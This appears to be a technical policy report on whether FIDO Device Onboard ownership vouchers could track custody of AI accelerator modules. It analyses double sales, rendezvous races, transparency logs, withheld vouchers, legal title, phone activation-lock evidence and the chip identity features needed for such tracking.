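Suppose maker M signs an accelerator module over to distributor D, and D sells it to two buyers, A and B. D signs an entry naming A's key and sends A the voucher. D then takes a copy of the voucher it kept from before the sale to A, signs an entry naming B's key, and sends it to B. Each buyer now has a valid voucher with two entries.

This is a deduction from the FIDO Alliance's rules for extending and checking vouchers, which don't require D to give up its old copy or tell anyone about the new entry.

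| Part of D's entry | In A's voucher | In B's voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of what came before | Hash of entry 0 | The same hash |
| Hash of identifier and description | The module's hash | The same hash |
| Next holder's key | A's public key | B's public key |
| Signature | Valid signature by D | Valid signature by D |

The offline checks compare each entry only with earlier parts of the same voucher, so A can run every check before paying and still not learn that B exists.

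Someone who had both files could see the conflict immediately, because D's key has signed two different successors to the same entry. This can be fraud, but it can also have an innocent explanation. A may have cancelled its order, and D resold the module using its old copy of the voucher instead of waiting for A to extend the voucher back. Or A may have changed its key and asked D for a new version. The files don't show which successor D signed first, because entries have no dates.

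A dishonest distributor could use this to hide a diversion. D could show an export authority the voucher that ends at A, a licensed data centre, and ship the module to B. A might not know the voucher exists.

### The copy that ends in D's own key

D also still has the one-entry voucher that ends in its own key. D could use it to pose as the owner after the sale, as Bussa and colleagues found, or to onboard the module before shipping it. Onboarding would make A's voucher useless, but the voucher would still pass every offline check, so A could pay without noticing.

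D can then extend the replacement voucher to B. This version of the double sale is harder to detect because the two vouchers have different identifiers, different keys at the head and no entries in common. A registry that checked only for conflicting entries would miss the fraud, so it would also have to compare device certificates. B could notice the different key at the head only if it knew M's keys.

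### The race to onboard

Suppose A and B use the same rendezvous server and neither uses delegation. The dates in this example are invented, but the behaviour of the server and the module follows from the specification.

| Date | Event | Address the server gives the module |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | D signs the module over to A | None |
| 3 March | D signs the module over to B | None |
| 4 March | A registers | A's |
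| 5 March | B registers | B's |
| 6 March | A renews its registration | A's |
| 9 March | B renews its registration, and the module arrives at B's site | B's |
| 10 March | B switches the module on and onboards it | B's, until the registration expires |
| 16 March | A asks D why the delivery is late | None |

Whenever someone registers a valid voucher for the module's identifier, the server replaces the old address with the new one. Its reply contains only the length of time it will keep the registration, so buyer A doesn't learn that buyer B has replaced A's address. The date of sale has no effect. If A renewed every day at noon and B at 6 p.m., the server would send the module to A for six hours a day and to B for eighteen.

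If B switched the module on at 3 p.m., the module would therefore get A's address. It would connect to A over the internet, verify A's voucher and let A take control, even though the module was in B's building. B could unplug the module but could no longer use B's voucher to onboard it.

B can easily prevent this because it controls the network. It can run a local rendezvous server, which the module tries first under the FIDO Alliance's recommended settings, and it can block outbound connections. Redirecting A's address to B's server wouldn't work, though, because A signed that address. The module would find that B's owner key doesn't match the signature and end the session. The buyer who physically has the module therefore usually wins, provided it has set up its network carefully.

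If A's connection failed halfway, the module would keep its old credentials and B could still onboard it. Once either buyer finishes onboarding, the other's voucher stops working, unless the buyer who finished chose credential reuse.

Delegation changes the race because a server that supports it can store several delegates' addresses for one module, and a new delegate's registration doesn't replace the others. If delegates of both A and B registered, the server would probably keep both registrations. The module would then try the addresses in order of priority until one worked. The server's operator sets those priorities and so could influence which buyer wins.

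The losing buyer, A, sees only that the module never connects. A gets no notice from the server or the module that B has onboarded it, and has no reason to suspect fraud until the delivery is late. A's voucher is good evidence that someone with D's key signed the module over to A. To prove a double sale, A also needs B's voucher or some other record of B's purchase, and B may not want to provide it. D could still blame a cancelled order or a stolen key.

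### Could the rendezvous server catch the conflict?

In this example, the server receives both complete vouchers, so it could compare them. B's voucher differs from A's at entry 1, so the server could flag B's registration as a conflict. If A had instead resold the unopened module to another company, C, then C's voucher would contain all of A's entries and one more, and the server could accept C's registration as an ordinary resale.

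FDO doesn't require this comparison. Rejecting shorter vouchers, as Bussa and colleagues suggest, wouldn't help here because both vouchers have two entries. Preferring the longer one would make matters worse, because D could lengthen B's voucher by first signing the module over to another key it controls.

The server would also have to keep old vouchers long enough, and both buyers would have to use it. B could avoid the comparison by running a local server. A reliable check needs a record that every buyer consults, or someone who must approve each transfer.

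| Remedy | What companies submit | Who can block a transfer | Who can create a false record | What happens offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log with one current holder | Every new entry | The seller or the log's operator | The operator, by showing people different versions of the log | A buyer can check an old receipt but not whether a later sale has replaced it |
| Approval by the maker | A request that names the next buyer | The maker | The maker, by approving two buyers | The transfer has to wait |
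| IETF voucher | A request made when someone installs the device | The maker's service | The maker's service | The owner needs a voucher issued in advance |

### A log with one current holder

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates that authorities issue for websites. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. The logs are append-only, so operators can add records but can't secretly change or remove them. Each log's operator regularly signs a hash of the entire log. Anyone who kept an earlier hash can ask for proof that the log still contains everything it did at that time.

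An append-only log doesn't prevent conflicts by itself. A Certificate Transparency log will accept two certificates for the same site, since there are often good reasons to have both. A log of voucher entries that worked the same way would record D's sales to both A and B. Either buyer could discover the conflict only by checking the log.

The IETF has published a more general design that could support a stricter log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a "transparency service" that checks a signed statement against a policy before recording it, then issues a receipt that others can verify. The design mainly addresses software, but Birkholz and colleagues also consider it suitable for statements about hardware. A standard programming interface for such services was still awaiting publication in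 June 2026, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page.

The design leaves the policy to each application. For vouchers, it could allow only one current holder per device:

1. D submits the voucher with its entry for A.
2. The service verifies the chain and checks that D is the current holder in the log.
3. The service records the entry, makes A the current holder and issues a receipt.
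4. If D later submits an entry for B, the service rejects it because D is no longer the current holder.

A and B should each ask for a receipt before paying. If A doesn't, D can submit only B's entry to the log. The service would accept it because the log would still list D as the current holder.

The policy would also have to identify replacement vouchers by their device certificates. Otherwise D could onboard the module and register the replacement voucher as if it were for a different device.

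The module doesn't check the log, so if B is a smuggler who doesn't care about a receipt, B can still onboard the module with the voucher that the service rejected. The log protects honest buyers from D, but it can't stop D and B from working together. To stop them, makers would have to change the module's software to refuse a voucher without a valid receipt.

The log's operator could also cheat by keeping two versions, one that lists A as the current holder and another that lists B. Each buyer would get a receipt that matched its version. The buyers would discover this only if they or independent monitors compared the hashes the operator had signed.

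A customs officer without a connection could verify A's receipt but couldn't tell whether A had since sold the module. The officer could check a recent copy of the list of current holders, although it would miss any sale since the last download. With a 48-byte hash for each device certificate and another for each holder's key, a list for a million modules would take up about 96 megabytes, which easily fits on a phone.

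Birkholz and colleagues leave open how companies would notify each other of changes. A custody scheme would need to add a notification method, so that A would hear about D's attempt to register B without searching the log.

### A maker that approves each transfer

Each sale could instead require M's approval. D would send M a signed request naming A's key, and M would check its records and sign an approval. If D later sent a request naming B's key, M would refuse unless A had given up the module.

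FDO already allows something close to this for the first sale. M can keep the zero-entry voucher on its own server, wait for D to name its customer, and sign the first entry directly to A. D's key would never appear in the voucher, so D would have no entry to sign and no old copy to keep. The module would need no new software to enforce this, because it would reject any chain that M hadn't started.

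This only works once for each set of credentials. If A resold the unopened module, A could sign the module over to two buyers, just as D could have. M could instead sign a new first entry for the next buyer, but M would then have created a conflict itself, because A's voucher would stay valid until M replaced the module's credentials. With D left out of the voucher, a custody trail would also depend on M's records for D's part in the sale.

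*Secure Ownership Management and Transfer of Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (Sakib, Ali and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for transferring devices such as smart TVs and refrigerators. The system uses "self-sovereign identity", in which people keep signed credentials in a digital wallet and show them when needed. A blockchain, a shared append-only record kept by many computers, stores the identifiers and keys for checking the credentials.

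Sakib and colleagues also analysed the security of their system with ProVerif, the program that Bussa and colleagues used on FDO. ProVerif tests only the properties that researchers specify. For example, a proof that outsiders can't forge a credential wouldn't show that the issuer gives out only one per device. A maker that approved transfers through such credentials would still need a rule against approving two buyers for the same device, and others would need a way to check that it followed the rule.

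Sakib and colleagues review an earlier scheme by Leng and colleagues in which both the old and new owners must register with a trusted third party, and criticise it for creating a single point of failure. A maker that approved every transfer would create the same problem. If its service shut down, nobody could sell a module in the approved way. The maker could also refuse resales to sell more new modules, or because its government told it to.

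### The IETF's different voucher

The IETF has its own device voucher, which works differently from FDO's. *A Voucher Artifact for Onboarding Protocols* (Watsen, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the latest version. This draft, dated 26 October 2026, will replace the 2018 standard, RFC 8366. A service acting for the maker signs the voucher, and the device uses it to determine whose certificate to trust. The voucher contains the device's serial number and can include a creation date, both useful for tracking custody, but it does not record a chain of sales.

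BRSKI, defined in RFC 8995, is one of the protocols that use these vouchers. When someone installs the device, it contacts the owner's registrar, a server that controls which devices may join the network. The registrar requests a voucher from the maker's service and passes it to the device.

How this handles a double sale depends on the type of voucher. *A Voucher Artifact for Bootstrapping Protocols*, an earlier draft (Watsen, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), describes several. The maker's service can issue an "audit voucher" without a record of who owns the device, but it logs what it issues. If B had the module, B could probably get a voucher even though A had bought the module first. B's registrar could then check the log for registrars it didn't recognise. This might reveal that D had secretly onboarded the module before shipping it, though the log doesn't directly prevent such problems.

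For an "ownership audit voucher", the service also verifies the owner and issues vouchers only to that owner. This would prevent B from taking over A's module, as long as the service had A recorded as the owner. But Watsen and colleagues leave each onboarding protocol to determine who the owner is. If the maker relied on D's sales reports, D would still decide which buyer got the voucher.

An installation without a connection needs a voucher issued in advance. Normally, a voucher can include a random number from the device, which limits it to one attempt. A voucher issued in advance has no such number, and some never expire. If the service issued one to A and later another to B, the module would probably accept either. Watsen and colleagues recommend short lifetimes with regular renewal, which would shorten the period when both vouchers work. One of their sample vouchers expires after two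 weeks.

The service's log would record who asked to take control of a device, not who bought it. D could sell the boxed module through five brokers without adding anything to the log. The log would still fill a gap in FDO, because it would give the maker evidence of who installed the module without relying on the installer's records.

### Which buyer owns the module?

A valid voucher doesn't make either buyer the legal owner. Laws vary between countries, but they often favour the buyer who first took delivery in good faith, meaning without knowing about the other sale. Article 1198 of the French Civil Code gives priority to that buyer even if the other one bought first. In England, under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, a seller who still has the goods after one sale can pass good title to a second buyer who receives them in good faith. The Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have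 adopted with variations, often has a similar effect. If the first buyer leaves the goods with a merchant who deals in such goods, an ordinary customer of that merchant can acquire the first buyer's rights.

In the example, B would therefore probably keep the module, and A would have to claim its money back from D. FDO would usually give control to B too, since B has the module. But FDO doesn't check whether a buyer acted in good faith, so if B knew about the sale to A, B might control a module that legally belonged to A. A might also control a module that legally belonged to B, if A onboarded it remotely while it was in B's building.

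A public log could also affect the legal outcome. If B could have looked up A's purchase before paying, A might argue that B wasn't acting in good faith. A court would have to decide whether B had a duty to check the log.

Whoever holds a bill of lading can claim the goods from the carrier, so two valid originals could let two people claim the same goods. The United Nations adopted the Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records in 2017 to let countries recognise electronic versions of such documents. It requires a reliable method to identify the single authoritative record, keep it intact, and establish who has exclusive control of it.

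An ownership voucher doesn't meet these requirements by itself, because D, A and B can all have valid versions, and D can still sign another entry after passing the voucher to A. The Model Law also doesn't cover vouchers, because they don't entitle their holders to claim the goods from anyone. A log that records one current holder would come closer to exclusive control, but a country's law would still have to give that record legal effect.

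### The rule a registry would need

A registry that received both of D's entries would have to decide whom to list as the current holder. It should publish its rule in advance, because reasonable rules give different answers.

| Rule | Who wins in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First entry recorded | Whichever buyer's entry D submits first | The winner may never receive the module |
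| First delivery in good faith | B, if B didn't know about A | The registry needs evidence of delivery and of what B knew |
| First to onboard | B in the timeline, but A if the server had sent the module to A | A buyer could win control of a module it doesn't have |
| Maker's decision | Whichever buyer M approves | Everyone has to trust M |

The first rule is the easiest to automate and would encourage buyers to register promptly. But an export authority mainly wants to know where the module is, and under this rule the registry could list A while B was using the module. Registries could avoid this by keeping separate records of the holder named in the log, the company that has the module, and the legal owner.

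When two entries conflict, the registry should also keep both instead of deleting the losing buyer's. It could block further transfers until someone inspects the module, though D could then delay A's resale just by signing another entry. A time limit on the block would reduce that risk. If D claimed that the second entry was a mistake, the registry could ask both buyers for delivery records and have whoever claimed to have the module prove it with a fresh signature from the device key.

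## What happens if a voucher is withheld, lost or ignored?

A double sale leaves one module with two valid vouchers. It is probably more common for a company to have the module but no working voucher, or for nobody to update the voucher when the module goes to its next holder.

### When the seller keeps the voucher

Server builder S could ship 500 accelerator modules to operator O, then refuse to send the vouchers after a dispute over the invoice. FDO doesn't tie delivery of the vouchers to delivery of the hardware. Secure Device Onboard's guide for resellers treats extending a voucher and shipping the device as separate tasks, and leaves resellers to match vouchers with shipments. S could therefore also leave O without the right vouchers by accidentally sending those for another customer's order.

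Without the vouchers, O can't onboard the modules through FDO or sign them over to a later buyer. It can't verify the modules' signatures either, because the device certificates come with the vouchers. S still has versions of the vouchers that end in its own key, so it could take control of the modules in O's racks if O connects them to the internet. O should keep the modules on an isolated network until the dispute is over.

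O may be able to install software by hand and ignore FDO. S would then have little leverage, and the main damage would be to the custody trail, which would stop at S. If the accelerators did not run unless registered, S could leave O with 500 useless modules.

S may not be legally entitled to that power. In England, an unpaid seller generally loses its right to keep the goods once the buyer lawfully has them. But in the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a seller with a security interest in equipment make it unusable after the buyer defaults. A sales contract could settle the matter by stating whether delivery includes the voucher.

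The FIDO Alliance allows a company to download vouchers from the maker's server for devices it has "ordered or received". This helps O only if maker M signs O's key. If the stored voucher ends in S's key, O can download it but can't use it. M would also have to decide who is entitled to which vouchers, because "ordered or received" covers a thief who has the modules, and it covers O whether or not O has paid.

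O could also bypass S by going to distributor D, which probably kept its own version of each voucher and can use it to transfer the module directly to O. O should then onboard the module immediately, before S can. To a registry, this would look like a double sale, so D should file an explanation.

If neither D nor M will help, O needs a reset, which starts a new voucher and drops the earlier sales.

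### Escrow, payment or reissue

Companies could agree in advance on when the buyer gets the voucher.

| Arrangement | When O gets the voucher | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | When an outside agent confirms payment | S onboards the modules before shipping, so the deposited vouchers don't work |
| Release on payment | When S has the money | S demands more once O has the modules |
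| Reissue by the maker | When M has waited, say, 30 days without a valid objection | A thief applies, or O uses the process to avoid paying |

Escrow suits vouchers well. Before shipping anything, S signs the last entry, which names O's key, and deposits the voucher with an escrow agent. The agent can run the offline checks but can't take over a module without O's private key. At worst, a dishonest agent can release the voucher early or refuse to release it. To guard against a voucher that S has already made useless, O could insist that the agent also hold the payment until the modules onboard. O might then onboard them and claim that they had failed, so the agent would need the right to test some of them.

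Release on payment costs almost nothing to set up, but O is in a weak bargaining position once it has the modules and has planned around them. If O could have rented out all 500 at $2 an hour each, a 30-day delay would cost it $720,000. It might well pay a doubtful $100,000 claim to end the delay.

The maker could reissue the voucher even if S had disappeared. O would show M its order and delivery records, M would notify S, and after the waiting period M would sign a new first entry to O's key. CoPIRG Foundation's *Locked Out*, a report by a Colorado consumer group, proposes something similar for donated phones still locked to their previous owners. Recyclers would check each phone's identification number against databases of lost and stolen phones, and the maker would unlock those that nobody had reported within 30 days. Or the maker would ask the previous owner to confirm the donation,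 and unlock the phone at once if they did.

For accelerators, M could ask S first and wait only if S didn't answer. Silence is weak evidence of consent, because a warehouse that counts its stock every quarter might not notice a theft within 30 days. S could also routinely object to every request, and M would then have to judge other companies' contracts. Escrow therefore looks better for large orders. The fallback would be reissue when a seller has closed down and a court order when the parties are still in dispute.

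### Lost keys, insolvency and seizure

Losing the voucher file is a minor problem if someone has a copy, but losing the private key is more serious. The documentation on the FIDO Device Onboard site compares the voucher to a "ticket" and says onboarding won't work properly without it. The file isn't a security secret, so O can leave copies with its seller or a registry.

| What has happened | Who could restore the chain | What proof they should require |
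|---|---|---|
| O loses the file | S or a registry, by sending a copy | O's signature on a random number, made with the owner key |
| O loses its key before onboarding | S, by signing an entry to O's new key | Confirmation from O's registered representatives and a fresh signature from the module |
| O loses its key after onboarding | M or an approved refurbisher, by resetting the module | The same, plus a purchase record |
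| O becomes insolvent | The liquidator, using O's key | The court appointment and a list of the modules |
| A government confiscates the module | S or M before onboarding; a refurbisher afterwards | A final court order that identifies the module |

The timing matters because, once O has onboarded the module, it normally rejects anything that S or M signs with the old keys.

If O loses its owner key, sites that already have delegate certificates with the right permissions can keep onboarding modules until the certificates expire. Onboarding can give each module new credentials that don't depend on the lost key. O could also have an outside certificate company look after the owner key, using an option in version 2.0 that makes it a certificate authority's key. But nobody can extend a voucher that ends in such a key, so if O collapsed with 500 unopened modules, its liquidator would have to onboard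 each one before selling it with a voucher.

A liquidator also has to get the key. O's engineers may have left, and a cloud provider that holds the key for O may refuse to release it until someone pays the bill. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that merely keeping a bankrupt debtor's property does not breach the ban on acts to take control of it. A trustee might therefore need a separate court order to get the key or a withheld voucher.

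Once the liquidator has the key, the liquidator's signatures can't be told apart from those of O's former directors. A director who kept a copy of the key could sign modules over to a friend and claim to have done so before the insolvency. A registry could prevent this by freezing O's keys on the day the liquidator is appointed and accepting later entries only with the liquidator's countersignature.

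Police who hold modules as evidence haven't become their owners, so the registry should only freeze the record until a court decides. Seizures that cross a border are harder to handle, because M could receive contradictory orders if a court in one country awards the modules to the state while a court in another recognises O as the owner. M would presumably obey the country where it has the most to lose, and O's government might then stop trusting the record.

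M may also go out of business. *BRSKI* (Pritikin 2021), the specification for the IETF's onboarding protocol, discusses this in a section on the "Death of a Manufacturer". BRSKI depends on the maker more than FDO does, because a resale under BRSKI needs the maker's consent. Under FDO, sellers can extend existing vouchers without M, but only M can sign a new first entry. M could deposit its voucher keys with another company in advance, but thieves could then steal them from either company.

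### Evidence from phone activation locks

Phones provide large-scale evidence about devices that cannot be used without the right credential. Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in September 2013, stops a new user from setting up an iPhone without the previous owner's password.

According to Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015), the number of stolen iPhones fell by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York in the 12 months after the lock was introduced. The Register's *Now not even muggers want your iPhone* (2015) gives the same percentages for January 2013 to December 2014, a period that begins eight months before the lock. It also reports smaller falls for all smartphones, of 27 per cent in San Francisco and 16 per cent in New York.

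Some thieves may have switched brands. New York's attorney general, quoted in WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014), concluded from a rise in Samsung thefts that criminals had learned to target phones without the lock. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, urged caution about that conclusion. In San Francisco, Samsung thefts rose by 12 per cent and Apple thefts fell by 38 per cent, but thieves still took far more Apple phones.

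The lock didn't end the trade in stolen phones. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) counts 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in London in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025. One smuggling network sent up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in 2024 and 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. 9to5Mac reports that criminals have used illicit software to reset iPhones, and the police say thieves also trick or threaten owners into giving up passwords. Offences fell by another 19 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, but Apple had tightened its security while the police made hundreds of arrests, so the figures can't separate the two effects.

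This evidence applies best to accelerators stolen from a warehouse or truck, and poorly to diversion by a willing seller, who can hand over the passwords and private key along with the module. FDO is also weaker than Activation Lock after onboarding, because it goes dormant and doesn't stop anyone from using the hardware.

The lock has also made many legitimate phones unusable. Resource Recycling (2024) describes a letter in which refurbishers told the US telecommunications regulator that the Wireless Alliance, a Colorado recycler, scrapped more than 66,000 reusable iPhones between 2015 and 2019 because they were still locked. According to the CoPIRG Foundation, one in four iPhones the recycler received in 2018 was locked. VICE's *Why Tens of Thousands of Perfectly Good, Donated iPhones Are Shredded* reports that when the recycler surveyed random devices, more than 90 per cent had not been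 reported lost or stolen.

These numbers come from one company and don't fully agree. VICE reports 333,519 reusable iPhones from 2015 to 2018 and gives both 66,000 and 33,000 as the number with locks, so the locked share could be about 20 or 10 per cent. Digital Trends' *Apple Activation Lock prevents refurbished iPhones* quotes the company's founder as saying it receives 4,000 to 6,000 locked iPhones a month. At that rate, it would receive 66,000 in about a year to a year and a half.

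The share of accelerators left locked would probably be lower than the one in four seen with phones. Many phone donors don't know about the lock, whereas a company that pays thousands of dollars for a used module can demand a working voucher first. But one lost owner key could strand a whole cluster, while a forgotten password strands only one phone. The phone figures are a reason to set up a release procedure before it is needed, but they don't predict how many accelerators would need it.

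### When nobody reports the transfer

A custody trail can also fail without any dispute. Suppose O onboards a module and then sells it to another operator, P, without extending the replacement voucher. To use the module, P needs only O's passwords or a fresh operating system. O could also give P its private key, so that P could sign later entries as O. In either case, the voucher still identifies O as the owner.

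If a third company, Q, buys O itself, the module stays in the same rack and its key doesn't change. The voucher still correctly names O as the holder, but Q now decides who uses the module, and an export authority might have refused to license a sale to Q. The registry would need to require holders to report changes of control. The rule should set a threshold, such as half the voting shares, so that ordinary trading in a listed company's shares doesn't trigger constant reports.

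The last key in a leased module's voucher can belong to the leasing company or the operator, but not both. The FIDO Alliance also allows for a supplier that always onboards devices for its customer under contract and keeps reusing the same credentials. The voucher could then point to the supplier for the module's whole working life. A registry that records owner and operator separately should also record the date the lease ends, so that it can then check whether the module was returned.

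An honest operator that runs a module for four years adds no entries to its voucher, and neither does one that secretly sells the module in the first week. Suppose a registry covers 100,000 installed modules, of which 1,000 have gone to undisclosed buyers. If none of the others has changed hands, none of the 100,000 vouchers will have a new entry, and the records will give investigators no reason to check one module before another.

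London's police face a similar difficulty with stolen phones. They now share the phones' identifiers with Apple to learn whether the phones reappear, and early data suggest that many have not been reactivated. The lock may have worked, or someone may have broken the phones up for parts. Thieves can also hide phones deliberately, and officers recovered six that were wrapped in foil to block their signals.

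### Turning silence into a signal

A registry could require each module to sign a fresh random number every month, not only at onboarding, to prove that it still exists. Under FDO's privacy guidelines, the module would need either a separate identity key for this or an exception.

The number of false alarms would depend on why modules that were not diverted miss the deadline. In the example of 100,000 modules, suppose that 900 of the 1,000 diverted modules never respond. Of the other 99,000, suppose that 1 per cent are in storage or broken for months, and that 2 per cent of the rest randomly miss the deadline in any given month because of maintenance or network faults. All of these rates are invented.

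| Months missed in a row | Honest modules flagged | Diverted modules flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,950 | 900 | 23% |
| 2 | 1,029 | 900 | 47% |
| 3 | 991 | 900 | 48% |

Waiting for a second missed month removes most of the random failures, but waiting longer hardly helps, because the stored and broken modules will miss those months too. O could report these modules in advance. If it reported nine in ten, about 90 per cent of the alarms after three months would be real. A dishonest operator could also report diverted modules as broken, so the registry would have to check some of these reports.

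The other 100 diverted modules never trigger an alarm. P can keep its module connected to O's server, which passes the random numbers along. Periodic proof is therefore better at detecting missing modules than at catching a seller and buyer who cooperate.

Inspection can also catch missing modules. If O has 10,000 modules on record and 100 are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. The inspector must choose the sample, and must visit all of O's sites at about the same time if O could move modules between them. A module that seems to be missing may be at a repair shop or recorded incorrectly, but O can usually clear up the false alarm by producing the module or the repair record. The main limits are cost and whether the country lets inspectors in.

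Making O liable for a module until the next holder accepts it in the registry would give O a reason to report the transfer. Similarly, a person who sells a car without notifying the authorities may keep receiving its fines. O would then refuse to ship to a buyer who wouldn't provide a key and a countersignature. This is the cheapest of the measures, and it works even if the registry never records where the module went.

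The rule could also punish the wrong company. S could pass responsibility to O without O's consent, so the rule should require O's countersignature. O also needs a way to end its liability after a theft, but a smuggler could report a theft that never happened. The registry could require a police report and look for patterns. Inspectors should visit a company that reports losing 200 modules to burglars twice in a year.

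Liability has little effect on a shell company that dissolves after passing the modules on. An authority could require new holders to post a deposit or buy insurance, which would at least leave some money to claim. But honest start-ups would have to pay too, and an amount high enough to deter a smuggler expecting a large profit would leave some start-ups unable to afford accelerators.

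## What would AI chips need in order to use vouchers?

Inspections, deposits and monthly checks all work better if a registry can challenge the accelerator directly. Many current accelerators already have a private key they can use to respond, but the key identifies the chip, not the company that bought it.

### What do today's chip identities prove?

These keys mainly help customers protect secrets. Before a company loads a valuable AI model onto a rented chip, it wants evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Through *attestation*, the chip signs a report on its identity and firmware, and the customer checks the signature against the maker's certificates.

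During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU. Software, firmware and the host computer never have access to the key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The company's online service compares the GPU's report with reference values for unmodified firmware, usually once, when a protected workload starts. To run this service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, and deletes both when it no longer needs them. These records might show which network a GPU was on, but not who owned it. An operator that never runs protected workloads may have no reason to contact the service.

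AMD gives its MI355X accelerator an identity based on DICE, a method that derives keys from a secret inside the device and a hash of the software it starts. The identity verifies that the GPU is authentic, but AMD doesn't mention an owner in its data sheet. AMD (2026) advertised secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs when it launched the newer MI400 series, but no record of ownership. Intel describes a chain of signed firmware for its Gaudi accelerators, which helps keep altered firmware off them but doesn't by itself distinguish one Gaudi from another.

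Google has the closest thing to a custody register. When it makes its Titan security chips, it stores each chip's key material in a database with information about the chip's origin, according to Google Cloud. Google extended its wider security architecture to its own accelerators, called TPUs, with the sixth generation, according to its paper on private AI computing. But Google built the Titan system for its own data centres, so it doesn't have to persuade rival companies to report their sales.

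According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, that architecture also uses Caliptra to give each silicon package a unique identity. Caliptra is an open design for a small security block inside a chip. Version 2.0 of its specification, published in 2025 by the open-hardware group CHIPS Alliance, covers data-centre GPUs and other accelerators. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to it.

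Caliptra records an owner in a limited sense. The chip's maker and its owner both sign the firmware, and Caliptra includes a hash of the owner's public keys in a certificate that outsiders can check. Unless someone has also fixed that hash in the chip's fuses, the owner is whoever signed as owner on the firmware the chip last started. The certificate shows one current key, without a company name or any earlier owners.

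### Owner keys without a sales history

Some network cards have room for an owner's certificate. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 stores its factory certificates in one slot and lets customers put their own in others, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The newer ConnectX-9 does the same. But NVIDIA accepts only its own certificates on the separate security chips it calls external roots of trust. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, is drafting a common way for owners to install identity certificates. Engineers from Google and AMD were due to speak about this at the group's October 2026 summit, according to the CHIPS Alliance.

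Hillier and Zhang, both of NVIDIA, wrote a design for the Open Compute Project that goes further by letting owners lock a device to their own firmware. The owner installs one key to approve firmware and another to control the lock. To sell the device, the owner unlocks it and returns it to an unowned default state, and the buyer then installs new keys.

Hillier and Zhang deliberately left out a signed transfer from one owner to the next. They argue that these transfers cause serious operational and logistical problems for very large operators, especially when equipment enters or leaves service. This is probably the best evidence that the industry would resist vouchers for accelerators. FDO avoids some of the work because companies can extend a voucher while the device is switched off. But every seller still has to manage keys and send each buyer the correct voucher.

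A signed transfer is technically possible, though. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, requires either the chip's creator or its current owner to endorse the next owner's keys, according to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*. A custody scheme would still have to archive those endorsements outside the chip.

### What would a maker have to add?

| FDO needs | What already exists | What a maker would have to add |
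|---|---|---|
| A lasting device key and certificate | Device identities in NVIDIA's Blackwell, AMD's MI355X and chips with Caliptra | Probably a separate key for FDO |
| A confidential HMAC secret | Protected secrets for the chip's own identity | Space for another 32 or 64 bytes |
| Protected storage that FDO can rewrite | Storage for owner keys in Hillier and Zhang's design | Space for the identifier, key hash and rendezvous instructions |
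| Software for TO1 and TO2 | Open-source FDO programs for ordinary computers | A version for the module's security processor |
| A network path | The server's network connection | A relay between the server and the module |

A chip would need little storage. With FDO's larger hashes, the secret, identifier and key hash take up 128 bytes in total, and the description and rendezvous instructions add a little more.

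The device key is harder to provide, because a voucher contains the device certificate and the matching private key has to stay the same until onboarding. Caliptra reserves its permanent key for its own start-up code, which uses it only to certify another key. The keys available to later firmware depend on a hash of that firmware. If server builder S updated a module's firmware before shipping it, those keys would change, and the module's signatures would no longer match its certificate. A maker could avoid this by creating a separate FDO key at the factory and certifying it there.

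Caliptra signs its certificates with both the P-384 curve, which FDO supports, and ML-DSA-87, a post-quantum method that FDO doesn't yet support.

An accelerator module may also lack its own connection to the data-centre network. An MI355X connects to its host through PCIe, a link inside the server. The FIDO Alliance allows devices to send FDO messages over such links, so the host could relay them. The management controller, a small computer that lets staff operate the server remotely, could also relay them. FDO protects the messages, so a malicious relay could block onboarding but couldn't take over the module.

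It is unclear whether any accelerator, network card or management controller on sale today supports FDO. The FIDO Alliance lists edge servers, routers and switches among the devices that could use it, but not accelerators. The Alliance also promotes FDO as a way to onboard a secure subsystem separately from the rest of a machine, which is roughly what an accelerator module would need.

### Onboarding in a closed data centre

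Operator O may want to keep its cluster off the internet entirely. It could still onboard modules as follows:

1. O brings in the vouchers and a recent list of revoked certificates, for example on a removable drive.
2. O runs a rendezvous server and an onboarding server inside the network, and sets its local name service to direct "rvserver.local" to the rendezvous server.
3. O registers the modules, and onboarding proceeds as usual over internal addresses.

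The network only has to let the module reach both servers. In a FIDO Alliance example, the module and both servers have private addresses that begin with 192.168.

A registry outside the network would learn nothing from this. It could give O random numbers for the modules to sign and have O carry the signatures out on a drive, but it would have to allow days for this instead of minutes. A dishonest operator could use that time to bring a module back from another site.

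### Die, module, board or server?

AMD builds each MI355X module from eight compute dies, which are separate pieces of silicon in one package, and eight modules fit on one board. A server with eight of these modules could have from 1 voucher, covering the whole server, to 64, one for each compute die. Intel's Gaudi 3 board also carries eight separate modules. The sizes below are estimates based on the sample voucher and assume three entries per voucher.

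| Unit | Vouchers per server | Total size | If O sells one module to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 64 | 136 kilobytes | Eight vouchers can go with it |
| Module | 8 | 17 kilobytes | One voucher can go with it |
| Board of eight modules | 1 | 2.1 kilobytes | The voucher stays with the board |
| Whole server | 1 | 2.1 kilobytes | The voucher stays with the server |

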